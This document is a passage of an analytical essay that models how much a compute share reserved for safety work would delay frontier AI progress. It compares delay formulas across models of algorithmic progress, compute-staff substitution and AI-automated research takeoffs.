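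Other evidence suggests the experiments understate the role of scale. Gundlach and colleagues count the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each word, as a constant twofold. Forethought cites studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that grow with compute. Forethought also thinks that training models to reason through trial and error probably works better at larger scale, but says nobody has measured this cleanly.

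Even if this account of the past is right, it might not predict what happens under a rule. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the evidence that past methods favoured large training runs, but suggests that developers may have looked for such methods because they expected compute to keep growing. Under a long-term limit, they might learn to make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. This argument seems more relevant to a hard cap on training runs than to a 25 percent cut. Under a share rule, compute still grows fivefold a year, so developers would have almost as much reason as before to look for methods that work best at scale.

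About a month and a half seems a fair central estimate of the progress lost to the 25 percent cut, if the search for better methods continues at its old pace. I trust the range of one to two months more than any single figure in it, because the best evidence on scale stops in 2023 and much recent progress has come from data and post-training.

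## How a cut in experiments slows better methods

The central estimate of a month and a half assumes that researchers with a quarter fewer chips would keep finding better methods as fast as before. They would probably find them more slowly, because they test most new methods by training models with them, often at several sizes, before their company risks an expensive final run.

These experiments take up most of a frontier company's research compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on final training runs. It based its estimate for final runs on the likely training cost of the models OpenAI released over about a year. The most expensive was GPT-4.5, which was probably trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the middle of those ranges gives about $400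 million. The other $4.5 billion paid for trial runs, synthetic data (training data that AI models generate), basic research and other development work.

The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the end of the year. OpenAI doesn't seem to be unusual. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used stock-market filings to estimate that final runs took 12 percent of research compute spending at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. Experiments probably have a smaller share of operations than of spending, because chips sit idle more often between trial runs and while researchers fix bugs than during final runs.

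### A model of how experiments produce methods

Whitfill and colleagues describe the link between experiments and progress with two equations. The first makes a model's time horizon depend on its effective compute:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

Here *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is the multiplier from better methods. The second equation comes from the economics of innovation and describes how *A* grows:

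d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − *β*) *E*^*λ*

*E* is experiment compute. The exponent *λ* measures how strongly the pace of the search depends on it. If *λ* is 1, doubling experiment compute doubles the pace. If *λ* is lower, the pace less than doubles because some of the extra work overlaps. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of methods is proportional to *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*, so it rises with experiment compute and falls as methods improve.

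If experiment compute stayed constant, algorithmic progress would slow down and eventually almost stop. If it grows at a steady rate *g*, the two effects settle into balance, and methods improve at the rate

*a* = (*λ*/*β*) *g*

For instance, if *λ*/*β* is 0.68 and experiment compute grows fivefold a year, methods can improve threefold a year. Progress in methods is then proportional to growth in compute, and so is growth in the time horizon.

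This result depends on leaving people's work out of the model of how better methods are found. Whitfill and colleagues do so partly to simplify the mathematics, and they acknowledge that others may dispute the choice. The assumption also means that AI systems doing research can't greatly speed up the search without more chips.

They also assume that experiment compute and training compute grow at similar rates. They suggest that the result could also hold if a company divided its compute according to the returns from each use. But with the values they use, such a company would spend nearly equal amounts on experiments and final runs, while OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments. The result therefore depends mainly on the assumption of similar growth rates.

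### The test on Llama and Qwen

The model predicts that, if methods stay the same, the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and that the slope is the same for different sets of methods. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. They inferred Qwen's time horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama, they ran tasks from METR, the research organisation that developed the time-horizon measure, though less carefully than METR normally does.

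They fitted one slope to 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. That slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation. The trend flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. To adjust for this, they replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training error. The slope then explained 95 percent of the remaining variation. After the adjustment, ten times as much compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

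The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude, but it comes from only two families and tests only the first equation. Many other models would also predict a straight line between compute and capability. Because the comparison holds methods fixed, it can't show whether more experiments lead to better methods, which is the link that matters for the delay.

### The forecast for slower compute growth

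Whitfill and colleagues forecast that, under OpenAI's spending plans, models will complete one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. The forecast also assumes that the number of operations a dollar buys keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate, and that compute keeps growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate.

The delay is longer if the flattening at the top of the Llama and Qwen lines is real, because each further gain in capability then takes more compute, which the company has to add during the years of slow growth. In a version of the model that allows for the flattening, one-week tasks arrive seven years late instead of two.

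These delays come from slower growth in compute, so they are a poor guide to the delay from a constant safety share, which lowers the amount of capability compute but not its growth rate. If compute grows fivefold a year, a constant cut would have to remove 99.8 percent of a company's capability compute to cause a four-year delay.

### The formula when compute drives part of algorithmic progress

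Finding better methods probably depends partly on compute. Let *f* be the fraction of algorithmic growth that compute drives. Whitfill and colleagues' main model sets *f* to 1, while the simplest formula with algorithmic progress sets it to 0. A formula for the values in between follows from their reasoning in a few steps, though they don't derive it.

Without a rule, the logarithm of effective compute rises by *g* + *a* a year. Compute growth of *g* produces *fa* of the growth in methods, so each unit lost from the logarithm of compute eventually costs another *fa*/*g* units of methods. A cut *d* therefore lowers the logarithm of effective compute by

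−ln(1 − *d*) × (1 + *fa*/*g*)

The company makes up this loss at the rate *g* + *a*. Dividing the loss by that rate and rearranging gives

delay in years = −ln(1 − *d*) / *g* × (*g* + *fa*) / (*g* + *a*)

The last fraction is the compute-driven share of progress. The formula has the same form as the one for methods that save more in larger training runs, but *f* also includes methods that researchers find through experiments. The table shows the formula's results for a 25 percent cut at fivefold compute growth.

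| Fraction of algorithmic growth that compute drives (*f*) | Methods improve 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 months | 1.0 month | 0.9 months |
| One quarter | 1.5 months | 1.3 months | 1.2 months |
| One half | 1.7 months | 1.6 months | 1.5 months |
| Three quarters | 1.9 months | 1.9 months | 1.8 months |
| 1 | 2.1 months | 2.1 months | 2.1 months |

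The value of *f* changes the delay by more months when the cut is deep. With methods improving threefold a year, a 90 percent cut causes a delay of 10 months if *f* is 0, 14 months if it is 0.5 and 17 months if it is 1.

### How the delay builds up

The formula gives the delay after the search for methods has adjusted to the cut. On the first day of a rule, researchers still have every method they found earlier. The cut makes training runs smaller immediately, but the absence of methods that researchers would have found with the missing chips only becomes noticeable later.

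Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of this adjustment at "on the order of months". Their second equation allows a more exact calculation. Suppose methods improve threefold a year, *f* is 1 and doubling experiment compute doubles the pace of the search. The 25 percent cut then delays a model due on the first day by 1.4 months, one due after six months by 1.8 months, one due after a year by 2.0 months and one due after two years by 2.1 months. If experiments overlap more, so that *λ* is a half, the delay takes about three years to reach 2.1 months.

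If the government lifted the rule, the company could resume full-sized training runs immediately, but it would need a year or two to find most of the methods it had missed.

A company could also change the timing of the delay by keeping its final training runs at full size. If those runs use 10 percent of research compute, as at OpenAI, the company would have to cut everything else by 28 percent instead of 25. Its next AI model would then arrive on time. In the two-equation model, the delay grows slowly from zero and levels off at about a month, less than half the delay from an even cut.

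That return on final runs seems too high. If they produced so much progress with so little compute, companies would presumably already give them more than a tenth. The current split suggests that experiments contribute more than the model implies, or that other limits keep final runs small.

### How well people can replace missing chips

Researchers who are short of chips can plan experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and stop bad ones early. The better these substitutes work, the lower *f* is.

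In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add staff as an input to research. Compute gets a weight of *w* and staff a weight of 1 − *w*. A weight of one third means that 1 percent more compute raises research effort by a third of a percent. If staff numbers grow at the yearly rate *n*, in natural logarithms, their equation implies

*f* = *wg* / (*wg* + (1 − *w*)*n*)

They give compute a weight of about a third and use Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI's staff grew 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then lowers time horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. At fivefold compute growth, the same inputs make *f* about 0.6, and the 25 percent cut causes a 1.8-month delay. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites faster staff growth at frontier labs, two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. This would lower *f* to about a half, because hiring would then account for more of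 the past progress.

Spending gives another estimate of the weights. If a company spends its money well, the last dollar it spends on chips adds as much as the last dollar on researchers. Each input's weight then equals its share of spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 2024 estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute accounts for the other two thirds, *f* is about 0.8 and the delay is close to two months. The two methods give weights for compute that differ by a factor of two, but the delays all fall between 1.6 and 2.0 months.

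These weights apply to fairly small cuts. If a company loses most of its chips, each remaining one may matter more. How much more depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to staff when staff become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. A value above 1 means the two replace each other easily, while a value of 0 means research needs them in fixed proportions. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed a value of 1 for compute and scientists, then tested how much its results depended on that assumption.

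### The attempt to measure substitution

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate *σ* for AI companies from 27 yearly observations of compute, staff numbers and prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, and compute per employee rose by more than the change in relative prices. That gives an estimated *σ* of 2.58, which implies that compute and people are easy to substitute for each other.

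They then repeated the analysis, replacing raw compute with near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to a company's largest training runs. These experiments have become more expensive relative to wages because training runs have grown faster than the price of computing has fallen. The new estimate of *σ* is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that companies need people and near-frontier experiments in fixed proportions.

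The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments is constant in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Their staff numbers also include people who don't do research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they later co-wrote, still calls the findings inconclusive. In October 2026, Tadepalli wrote only that experiment compute "could be" a strong complement to research labour.

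The disagreement matters less than it seems for a 25 percent cut. The table shows how much research effort a company loses if compute and staff start with equal weight and staff numbers stay the same. The value of 0.7 is an estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing, and some people have used it as a proxy for the value in AI research.

| Elasticity of substitution (*σ*) | Effort lost with 25 percent less compute | Effort lost with 90 percent less compute |
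|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 13 percent | 54 percent |
| 1 | 13 percent | 68 percent |
| 0.7 | 14 percent | 76 percent |
| 0 | 25 percent | 90 percent |

It matters which row is right if a regulator is considering the AI Futures Project's full floors. For a pilot, only a value near zero would change the result much.

Even then, the cut might not slow the search for methods. Whitfill and Wu count near-frontier experiments by dividing research compute by training compute. If a company cuts both by a quarter, its largest model shrinks, each near-frontier experiment needs less compute, and the company can run as many as before. The delay would then be 1.3 months, as if *f* were 0. The number of experiments falls only if the company cuts research compute by a larger share to spare its final training runs.

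### Whether small experiments are enough

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that researchers can work around a shortage of chips. It points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed. A method that halves the compute needed for a given capability also lets researchers run twice as many experiments at that level.

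The note adds that substitution usually looks easier in studies covering longer periods, because companies have time to reorganise around the input they have most of. It estimates that *σ* in AI research is likely about 0.8 to 1. Forethought describes the note as rough, and the note mostly concerns a future with a huge supply of AI researchers. But a company under a permanent safety floor would also have time to reorganise.

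However, some methods fail when researchers scale them up. The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." It also suggests that researchers could have thought of training models to reason when GPT-2 was current, but that trying it on such a small model would probably have been a waste of time. Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

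A method that saves the most compute in large runs can still show its promise in small ones, as long as researchers can predict how the benefit grows. The first transformers took only around 10¹⁹ operations to train, less than a ten-millionth of the compute used in the largest run with a public estimate. Finding out which of many promising small results will hold up takes a lot of compute, so a cut probably hurts large-scale testing more than the search for ideas.

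### What researchers expect

AI researchers see compute as important but not as the only limit. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers to imagine that the previous decade had provided only half as much of each of five inputs. They thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed AI progress most, and less researcher effort and less progress in algorithms would have slowed it least, though the differences were fairly small. The question covered AI progress as a whole, so the answers include the direct benefit of larger training runs and don't isolate *f*.

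In a 2019 survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, 51 percent of participants expected unlimited compute to at least double the pace of AI research. The rest expected a smaller gain, which suggests they saw other limits, though few people in 2019 had experience with training runs on today's scale.

The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected the need to run experiments to hold back progress even if AI supplied abundant labour. But they thought this labour could learn much more from the same chips by designing experiments better, choosing projects better and running smaller trials. They also mentioned work that needs few large experiments, such as improving the software that lets a model use tools. A company with fewer chips and the same number of people could do some of this, but those people would have to find the time.

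### Companies that have fewer chips

Companies with little compute offer only an ambiguous test of how much a cut in experiments slows better methods. MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million on research compute over comparable periods, about 3 and 4 percent of what OpenAI spent in 2024. If capability depended only on a company's own compute, and compute grew fivefold a year, they would be around two years behind OpenAI. A smaller gap could mean that their researchers had made up for having less compute, but it could also mean that they had learned from the leaders.

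Denain and Wu list several ways a company can copy from its rivals, including published work, rumours and data from stronger models. Anthropic has said that MiniMax used more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. Denain and Wu expected companies that copy to skip some experiments and spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12 percent if its Hailuo models are excluded. Denain and Wu don't draw a firm conclusion, because they have data on three companies and the margins of error are wide. In any case, a leading company under a safety floor would have fewer rivals to copy from.

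Anthropic is a more useful comparison because it works at the frontier. By Epoch AI's estimates, it had about a third less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, this alone would put Anthropic 1.7 months behind with *f* at 0, and 2.8 months behind with *f* at 1. Irregular release dates could easily hide the five-week difference between those two figures. The companies also divide their compute differently and employ different people, so we can't estimate *f* from this comparison either.

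### A plausible range for *f*

The estimates based on staff and spending cover the search for new methods but leave out existing methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. If those existing methods account for half of algorithmic progress, as Forethought's calculation suggests, then *f* is at least 0.5 even if the search needs no compute. If compute also drives 60 percent of the remaining progress, *f* is 0.8. A range of 0.5 to 0.8 seems reasonable. If methods improve threefold a year, the 25 percent cut would then cause a delay of 1.7 to 2.0 months.

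Progress from better data could pull *f* below that range. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments where models learn by trial and error. A safety floor would directly reduce only the data that a company generates with its own capability compute, not the data that outside suppliers and human experts produce.

A floor could also take people away from capability research, since someone has to run the added safety experiments. If capability staff and compute were both cut by 25 percent, the delay could exceed the basic 2.1 months, because staff grows more slowly than compute and would take longer to replace. If staff grows 1.6-fold a year and methods improve threefold a year, Whitfill and colleagues' weights give a delay of about 2.9 months. Hiring more safety researchers from outside would avoid some of the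 added delay.

Companies could measure the effect of missing compute much better than outsiders can. A company could give randomly chosen research teams a quarter less compute for several months and compare their results with other teams' results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes randomised tests and surveys of managers. A short test might miss the gains from reorganising. It would also have to count methods that look promising in small experiments but fail in large ones.

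## The delay when AI systems do the research

The range of 1.7 to 2.0 months assumes that people do the research. A safety floor that takes a quarter of a company's capability compute leaves its human staff in place, and they can make up part of the loss by planning experiments more carefully. AI systems that do research run on the same chips as the experiments, so if they did all the work, the same cut would remove a quarter of the researchers as well as a quarter of the experiments.

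### Researchers that run on chips

Losing a quarter of its chips costs a company with a fixed human staff 13 or 14 percent of its research effort, if people and chips can replace each other reasonably well. If AI systems do the research, the loss is 25 percent however well researchers and chips can replace each other, because the company can run a quarter fewer researchers and has a quarter fewer chips for experiments. Moving chips from running researchers to running experiments doesn't reduce this loss, because the company could already do that before the rule.

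As AI does more of the research labour, the delay changes less than the research effort does. Suppose compute has a weight of one third in research and labour two thirds, compute grows fivefold a year, the human staff grows 1.6-fold a year, and methods improve threefold a year. The 25 percent cut then causes a delay of 1.8 months if people supply all the labour and 1.9 months if AI supplies a quarter of it. If AI supplies all of it, every input to research grows with compute, and the delay is 2.1 months, the same as in the basic formula.

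Automation also creates a feedback loop, because a better AI model is a better researcher and helps build the next model sooner. Past trends barely reflect this loop, since the ability of human researchers changes little from year to year. The rates of algorithmic progress measured up to 2025 could therefore be much too low for a period of automated research. A small setback might also keep growing, because a company that falls behind has weaker AI models doing its research, and they work more slowly.

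### How much of the research AI does now

The companies' own figures suggest that AI already does a substantial part of the work. Soni reported the company's claim that Claude now leads a quarter of the work of building Anthropic's next models, and Anthropic has tens of thousands of agents working on research and engineering.

It's hard to tell from such figures how much faster research is going. Suppose the quarter of the work that Claude leads used to take a quarter of the researchers' time. If Claude needed no help with it, people could spend all their time on the rest, and the company would get through its research up to a third faster. The gain would be smaller if people had to check the results, or if experiments were already waiting for chips. It could be larger if the agents also did useful work that people wouldn't have had time for. The figures also come from the company that sells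 the model, and a count of agents doesn't show what they achieved.

The AI share of research compute is even less clear. It may have been 12 percent at Anthropic in July 2026, but press reports differ on what that figure measures.

Forecasters have also had trouble measuring how much AI speeds up research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) noted that many AI researchers already claimed to work faster with AI, but said the actual speedup was unclear. The project's members had lowered their estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it fully automates coding. That change and a better treatment of diminishing returns made their median date for a superhuman coder about two years later. One member, Daniel Kokotajlo, wanted a careful study every six months of how much AI speeds up programmers, which would give forecasters a trend to extrapolate.

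Full automation may be several years away. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a median forecast that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research and development by late 2032 if compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates. The AI Futures Project's members expect full automation of coding between 2027 and 2030. If a floor began in 2027, research might therefore be only partly automated during its first years, and the delay from a 25 percent cut should then lie between the values for human and automated research.

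### Gan's model of research speed

Gan's model can show whether self-improvement makes the delay grow. Capability *F* runs from 0 at the start of his takeoff period, when AI has just automated all software engineering, to 1 at the end, and it rises at the pace

d*F*/d*t* = *φ*(*F*) (*xK*)^*ε*

Here *K* is the company's total compute and *x* is the share for capability research, so *xK* is capability compute. Research productivity, *φ*(*F*), is how fast research goes with a model of capability *F* and a given amount of compute. In the scenario, research productivity rises tenfold over the takeoff period. The exponent *ε* measures how strongly the pace of research responds to compute. Gan sets it to one half, so doubling capability compute raises the pace by 41 percent and halving it lowers the pace by 29 percent.

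Total compute doubles every six months in the scenario. With *ε* at one half, the term (*xK*)^*ε*, which Gan calls research capacity, doubles every twelve months. At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

Two labs with the same capability have equally productive research models, even if one got there later. A fast lab and a slow lab therefore need the same total research capacity, summed over the months, to reach a given capability. At full speed, the total after *t* months is proportional to 2^(*t*/12) − 1, which is 1.83 at month 18.

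If a rule halves capability compute, research capacity is 0.71 times as large on any date. The lab reaches the end of the takeoff period when 2^(*t*/12) − 1 equals 1.83 / 0.71, or 2.59. This happens at month 22.1, a delay of 4.1 months.

A 25 percent cut multiplies research capacity by 0.87, the square root of 0.75. The required value is then 1.83 / 0.87, or 2.11. The lab finishes at about month 19.7, a delay of 1.7 months.

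With the same doubling time, the basic formula gives 6 months for the halving and 2.5 months for the 25 percent cut. The delays in Gan's model are about a third shorter, even though the model includes self-improvement. If compute didn't grow at all, the model's delays would be 7.5 and 2.8 months, longer than those from the basic formula.

Having AI systems do the research doesn't increase the delay, because the function *φ* drops out of the calculation. The slowed lab has weaker AI researchers on any given date, but the delay is the time between the dates on which the two labs have the same model, so it already includes the time lost to weaker researchers. Gan's formal results hold for any continuous, positive *φ*. If stronger self-improvement shortens the takeoff period, each month contains more progress, but a capability due 18 months after the rule begins still arrives 1.7 months late.

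### How the delay grows from zero to the basic value

Gan's equation for a constant research share gives the delay at every point of the takeoff period. Let *t*₁ be the original date of a capability, counted from the start of the rule, and let *m* = (1 − *d*)^*ε* be the factor by which the cut lowers research capacity. With *g* as the growth rate of compute,

delay = ln[1/*m* − (1/*m* − 1) e^(−*εg t*₁)] / (*εg*)

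On the first day, *t*₁ is zero and the bracket equals 1, so the delay is zero. As *t*₁ grows, the exponential term shrinks and the bracket rises toward 1/*m*, whose logarithm is −*ε* ln(1 − *d*). Dividing that by *εg* cancels *ε* and leaves the basic formula, −ln(1 − *d*) / *g*. The delay therefore approaches the basic value from below for every *ε*, and *ε* affects only how long that takes.

In Gan's model, compute affects only the pace of research, so a lab that has just lost a quarter of its chips still has its best model and has missed almost no research. The basic formula instead applies the full delay at once. The actual initial delay is probably somewhere between the two. A cut also makes the next training run smaller, which Gan's equation leaves out. In Whitfill and colleagues' two-equation model, the smaller run alone delays an AI model due on the first day of the cut by 1.4 months.

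The table shows the delay at the end of takeoff periods of different lengths, assuming a 25 percent cut from the start of each period. Compute doubles every six months throughout, so the basic formula would give 2.5 months in every cell.

| Length of the takeoff period at full speed | *ε* = 0.3 | *ε* = 0.5 | *ε* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 0.7 months | 1.1 months | 1.7 months |
| 18 months | 1.2 months | 1.7 months | 2.2 months |
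| 36 months | 1.8 months | 2.2 months | 2.5 months |

The delay has more time to build up in a longer takeoff period, but it adds proportionally less to the period's length. At an *ε* of one half, it lengthens a 9-month period by 12 percent and a 36-month period by 6 percent. The AI Futures Project's published forecasts, as Gan cites them, have medians of 9 to 18 months for the takeoff period, but 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. In a takeoff lasting several years, the delay would be very close to the basic value.

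Gan also reports the delay from moving one percentage point of total compute out of capability research, starting from its normal 50 percent share. In the main scenario, this delays completion by 0.11 months, or a little over three days. The delay is 0.08 months if *ε* is 0.3, and 0.09 months if research starts with 65 percent of compute, since one point is then a smaller fraction of the research programme. With *ε* at one half and research at 50 percent, the delay is 0.07 months in a 9-month takeoff period and 0.15 months in a 36-month one. The basic formula would give a delay of 0.17 months.

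The growth rate of compute matters less in a short takeoff than in the basic formula, because compute has little time to grow. If compute doubled every nine months instead of every six, the basic delay from a 25 percent cut would rise from 2.5 to 3.7 months, while the delay at the end of an 18-month takeoff would rise only from 1.7 to 1.9. With the fivefold yearly growth used in the basic example, the delay at the end of the takeoff would be 1.5 months, compared with a basic delay of 2.1.

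In the extreme case, where the takeoff ends before compute has grown at all, a 25 percent cut in compute makes every stage take 15 percent longer if *ε* is one half and a third longer if *ε* is 1. A six-month takeoff would last about one to two months longer.

### What the model assumes

Very little of this scenario is measured. The 18 months come from an illustrative example in the AI Futures Project's proposal. Gan assumes the tenfold rise in research productivity and the split of compute between uses, and he gives no measurement to support *ε*. The six-month doubling time for compute matches the growth of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which quadrupled in the year to mid-2026 to $5.56 billion a quarter. Gan calls this a fast case because Anthropic was among the fastest-growing labs and spending isn't the same as chips.

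Of these guesses, the exponent *ε* affects the delay most, and there are arguments for both high and low values when research is automated. If AI supplies all the labour, a cut in compute reduces researchers and experiments in equal proportion, which suggests a value near 1. But thousands of agents working at once may often repeat each other's work, so the lost quarter might be the least useful, which suggests a lower value. For an 18-month takeoff, the delay is 1.2 months if *ε* is 0.3 and 2.2 months if it is 1, a difference of only about a month.

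The delay could also depend on how the company divides the cut. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates progress after AI has replaced each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour per former employee. Losing a quarter of these AI researchers would barely slow the company's research, so it could take more than a quarter of the chips that run them and leave more for experiments. Research would then slow by less than it would under an even cut. The paper describes itself as "necessarily speculative" and assumes that half of recent AI progress came from compute and half from better software, which is close to the split that other evidence supports.

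### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project tested its full floors in a much more detailed model. Gan puts all the effects of better AI into one function, while this model represents coding and research taste separately. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

In the first of the model's three stages, AI learns to do all of a company's coding. The group starts from METR's trend in time horizons and guesses what horizon would correspond to full automation. It then adjusts the trend for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI's help with research along the way, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

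In the second stage, AI catches up with the best human researchers in research taste. How long this takes depends partly on how much automated coding speeds up research. A shortage of compute for experiments limits that speedup, because each experiment still has to run even if agents can write its code almost immediately. Better taste helps by getting more out of each run.

The third stage begins when AI has replaced all human researchers. AI can then improve its own taste, and the main uncertainty is whether each doubling of the research speedup takes less time than the one before. Better taste shortens the next doubling, but new ideas also get harder to find, which lengthens it. With the group's median parameters from December 2025, each doubling would take 20 percent longer than the last if only taste improved. In 38 percent of the simulations, the doublings got faster.

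The delay from a safety floor depends on whether the doublings get longer or shorter. If they get longer, rapid progress depends on a growing supply of chips, and in some of the group's simulations the takeoff stalled until the company had more compute. A cut in compute would then hold back progress for a long time, and the delay would have time to reach roughly the basic value. If the doublings get shorter, the takeoff may last only months, so the delay has less time to build up, though even a short delay would take up much of the takeoff.

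The group's earlier model counted only labour as an input to better software. Adding experiment compute delayed the median forecast for a superhuman coder by about a year, and expecting slower growth in compute and staff delayed it by about another year. But Eli Lifland, another member of the group, thinks the model may overstate the shortage of chips during a takeoff, because a company with an enormous supply of AI labour could shift to research that needs fewer experiments. For this and other reasons, he gives a 60 percent chance that AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in under three years, compared with 43 percent in the model.

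Like Gan's scenario, the model rests largely on judgement. The AI Futures Project says data support only some of its parameters and that the rest are "intuitive guesses." The model also assumes that progress in training data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Kokotajlo considers it the best available model of automated AI research but trusts its predictions of takeoff speed less than its predicted dates for events before takeoff.

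METR (2026) found that changing one parameter, how quickly successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the forecast date for full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has 8 parameters instead of 33, but it can't be used to check the group's forecast for the floors because it treats coding and taste as one skill and doesn't cover the takeoff period.

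### The projection for the full floors

In the AI Futures Project's projection, the minimum compute shares of 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety take effect when a company fully automates coding. This leaves 5 percent for capability research, and the group adds another 5 percent for spillover. It notes that the projection would look the same under a rule that gave customers 90 percent and left 10 percent for capability research. The August 2026 post uses a newer version of the model than the December 2025 one, so some details may have changed.

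The group ran the model with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median parameters and charts capability over time, but doesn't state the delays in the text. Gan's model gives a rough estimate of them. With spillover counted, the full floors reduce capability research from the equivalent of 51 percent of compute to 10 percent, a cut of 80 percent. An 18-month takeoff would then last 28.3 months, a delay of about 10 months. The basic formula gives a delay of 14 months at the same growth rate. Without spillover, the cut would be 90 percent and the delay 15 months, compared with 20 from the basic formula.

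The substitute suggests that the full floors would delay progress by most of a year in an 18-month takeoff, even when better AI is speeding up its own development. It doesn't reconstruct the group's charts. The group's model has a different starting split and treats experiments, coding and taste separately, and either of its two sets of parameters could produce a takeoff much longer or shorter than 18 months.

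### When the extra time comes

The AI Futures Project objects to its own proposal because a constant share adds most of the delay at fairly low levels of capability. It would rather slow the later part of the takeoff, when it expects the danger to be greater and when companies have smarter AI systems to help with safety research and AI governance. The group therefore thinks each extra month at that stage is worth more.

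Gan's equations show how uneven the extra time can be. For the takeoff period, the table gives the month in which the company's AI researchers reach each level of productivity, relative to the start.

| Productivity of the AI researchers | Full speed | 25 percent cut | Full floors with spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times the start | month 11.0 | month 12.2 | month 19.1 |
| 3.2 times | month 15.1 | month 16.6 | month 24.6 |
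| 5.6 times | month 17.0 | month 18.6 | month 27.1 |
| 10 times (end of the period) | month 18.0 | month 19.7 | month 28.3 |

The full floors add about ten months, and about eight of those come before the AI researchers are twice as productive as at the start. Going from 3.2 times to 10 times the starting productivity, which is half of the whole rise in capability, takes 2.9 months at full speed and 3.7 months under the floors. The floors therefore add less than a month to the most dangerous half of the rise. The 25 percent cut follows the same pattern and adds only about five days to that half.

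Most of the delay builds up early, for two reasons. Research is slowest at the start, when the AI researchers are weakest, so a given percentage slowdown adds more months then. The slowed lab also has more compute by the time it reaches the later capability levels. Under the full floors, its pace starts at 44 percent of what it would have been at the same capability without the rule and rises to about 80 percent by the end.

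The AI Futures Project expects pacing that begins earlier to delay the automation of coding but lengthen the takeoff itself by less than a later start would. If the 25 percent cut began two years before the takeoff period, Gan's formula would put the start of the period 1.9 months late and its end 2.3 months late, making the period only about 12 days longer. The total delay would be longer than with a later start, but nearly all of it would come before AI takes over the research.

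A regulator who wants more time near the end of the rise in capability has to make a deeper cut there. In Gan's scenario, adding three months to the second half of the rise would take a cut of about 80 percent during that half, because the lab is moving so fast by then. The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the risk a company may run each month, which would slow the company most when assessors think the danger is highest. This approach depends on assessors making good judgements under pressure from the companies.

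The AI Futures Project also suggests limiting which models may do research. For example, a company could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. While models improve slowly, a nine-month-old model is almost as good as the latest, but during a rapid takeoff it would be far behind. The group therefore projects that progress under this rule would be faster than under the compute floors at low levels of capability and slower at high levels. The rule would also delay progress little if the feedback from AI systems doing research turned out to be weak.

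Taking the time early can be better, however. Rivals can steal a company's model or train their own on its outputs, and the AI Futures Project concedes that a longer stay at low capability could limit what they get if security is weak. In Gan's calculations, early cuts also do better when a regulator lets customers give up a lot of service. An early cut delays every later capability, so safety researchers have more time before each one arrives, and the company spends the extra months with models that are still relatively safe.

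The two sides disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about safety research. In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety work at a given share of compute adds the same protection however strong the company's models are, and early findings remain useful until the end. The AI Futures Project expects stronger models to make the work much more productive. If it is right, a constant floor still delays the frontier by roughly the number of months the formulas give, but most of those months pass before the company has the models that could make the best use of them.

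## What the delay means in capability and in lead over rivals

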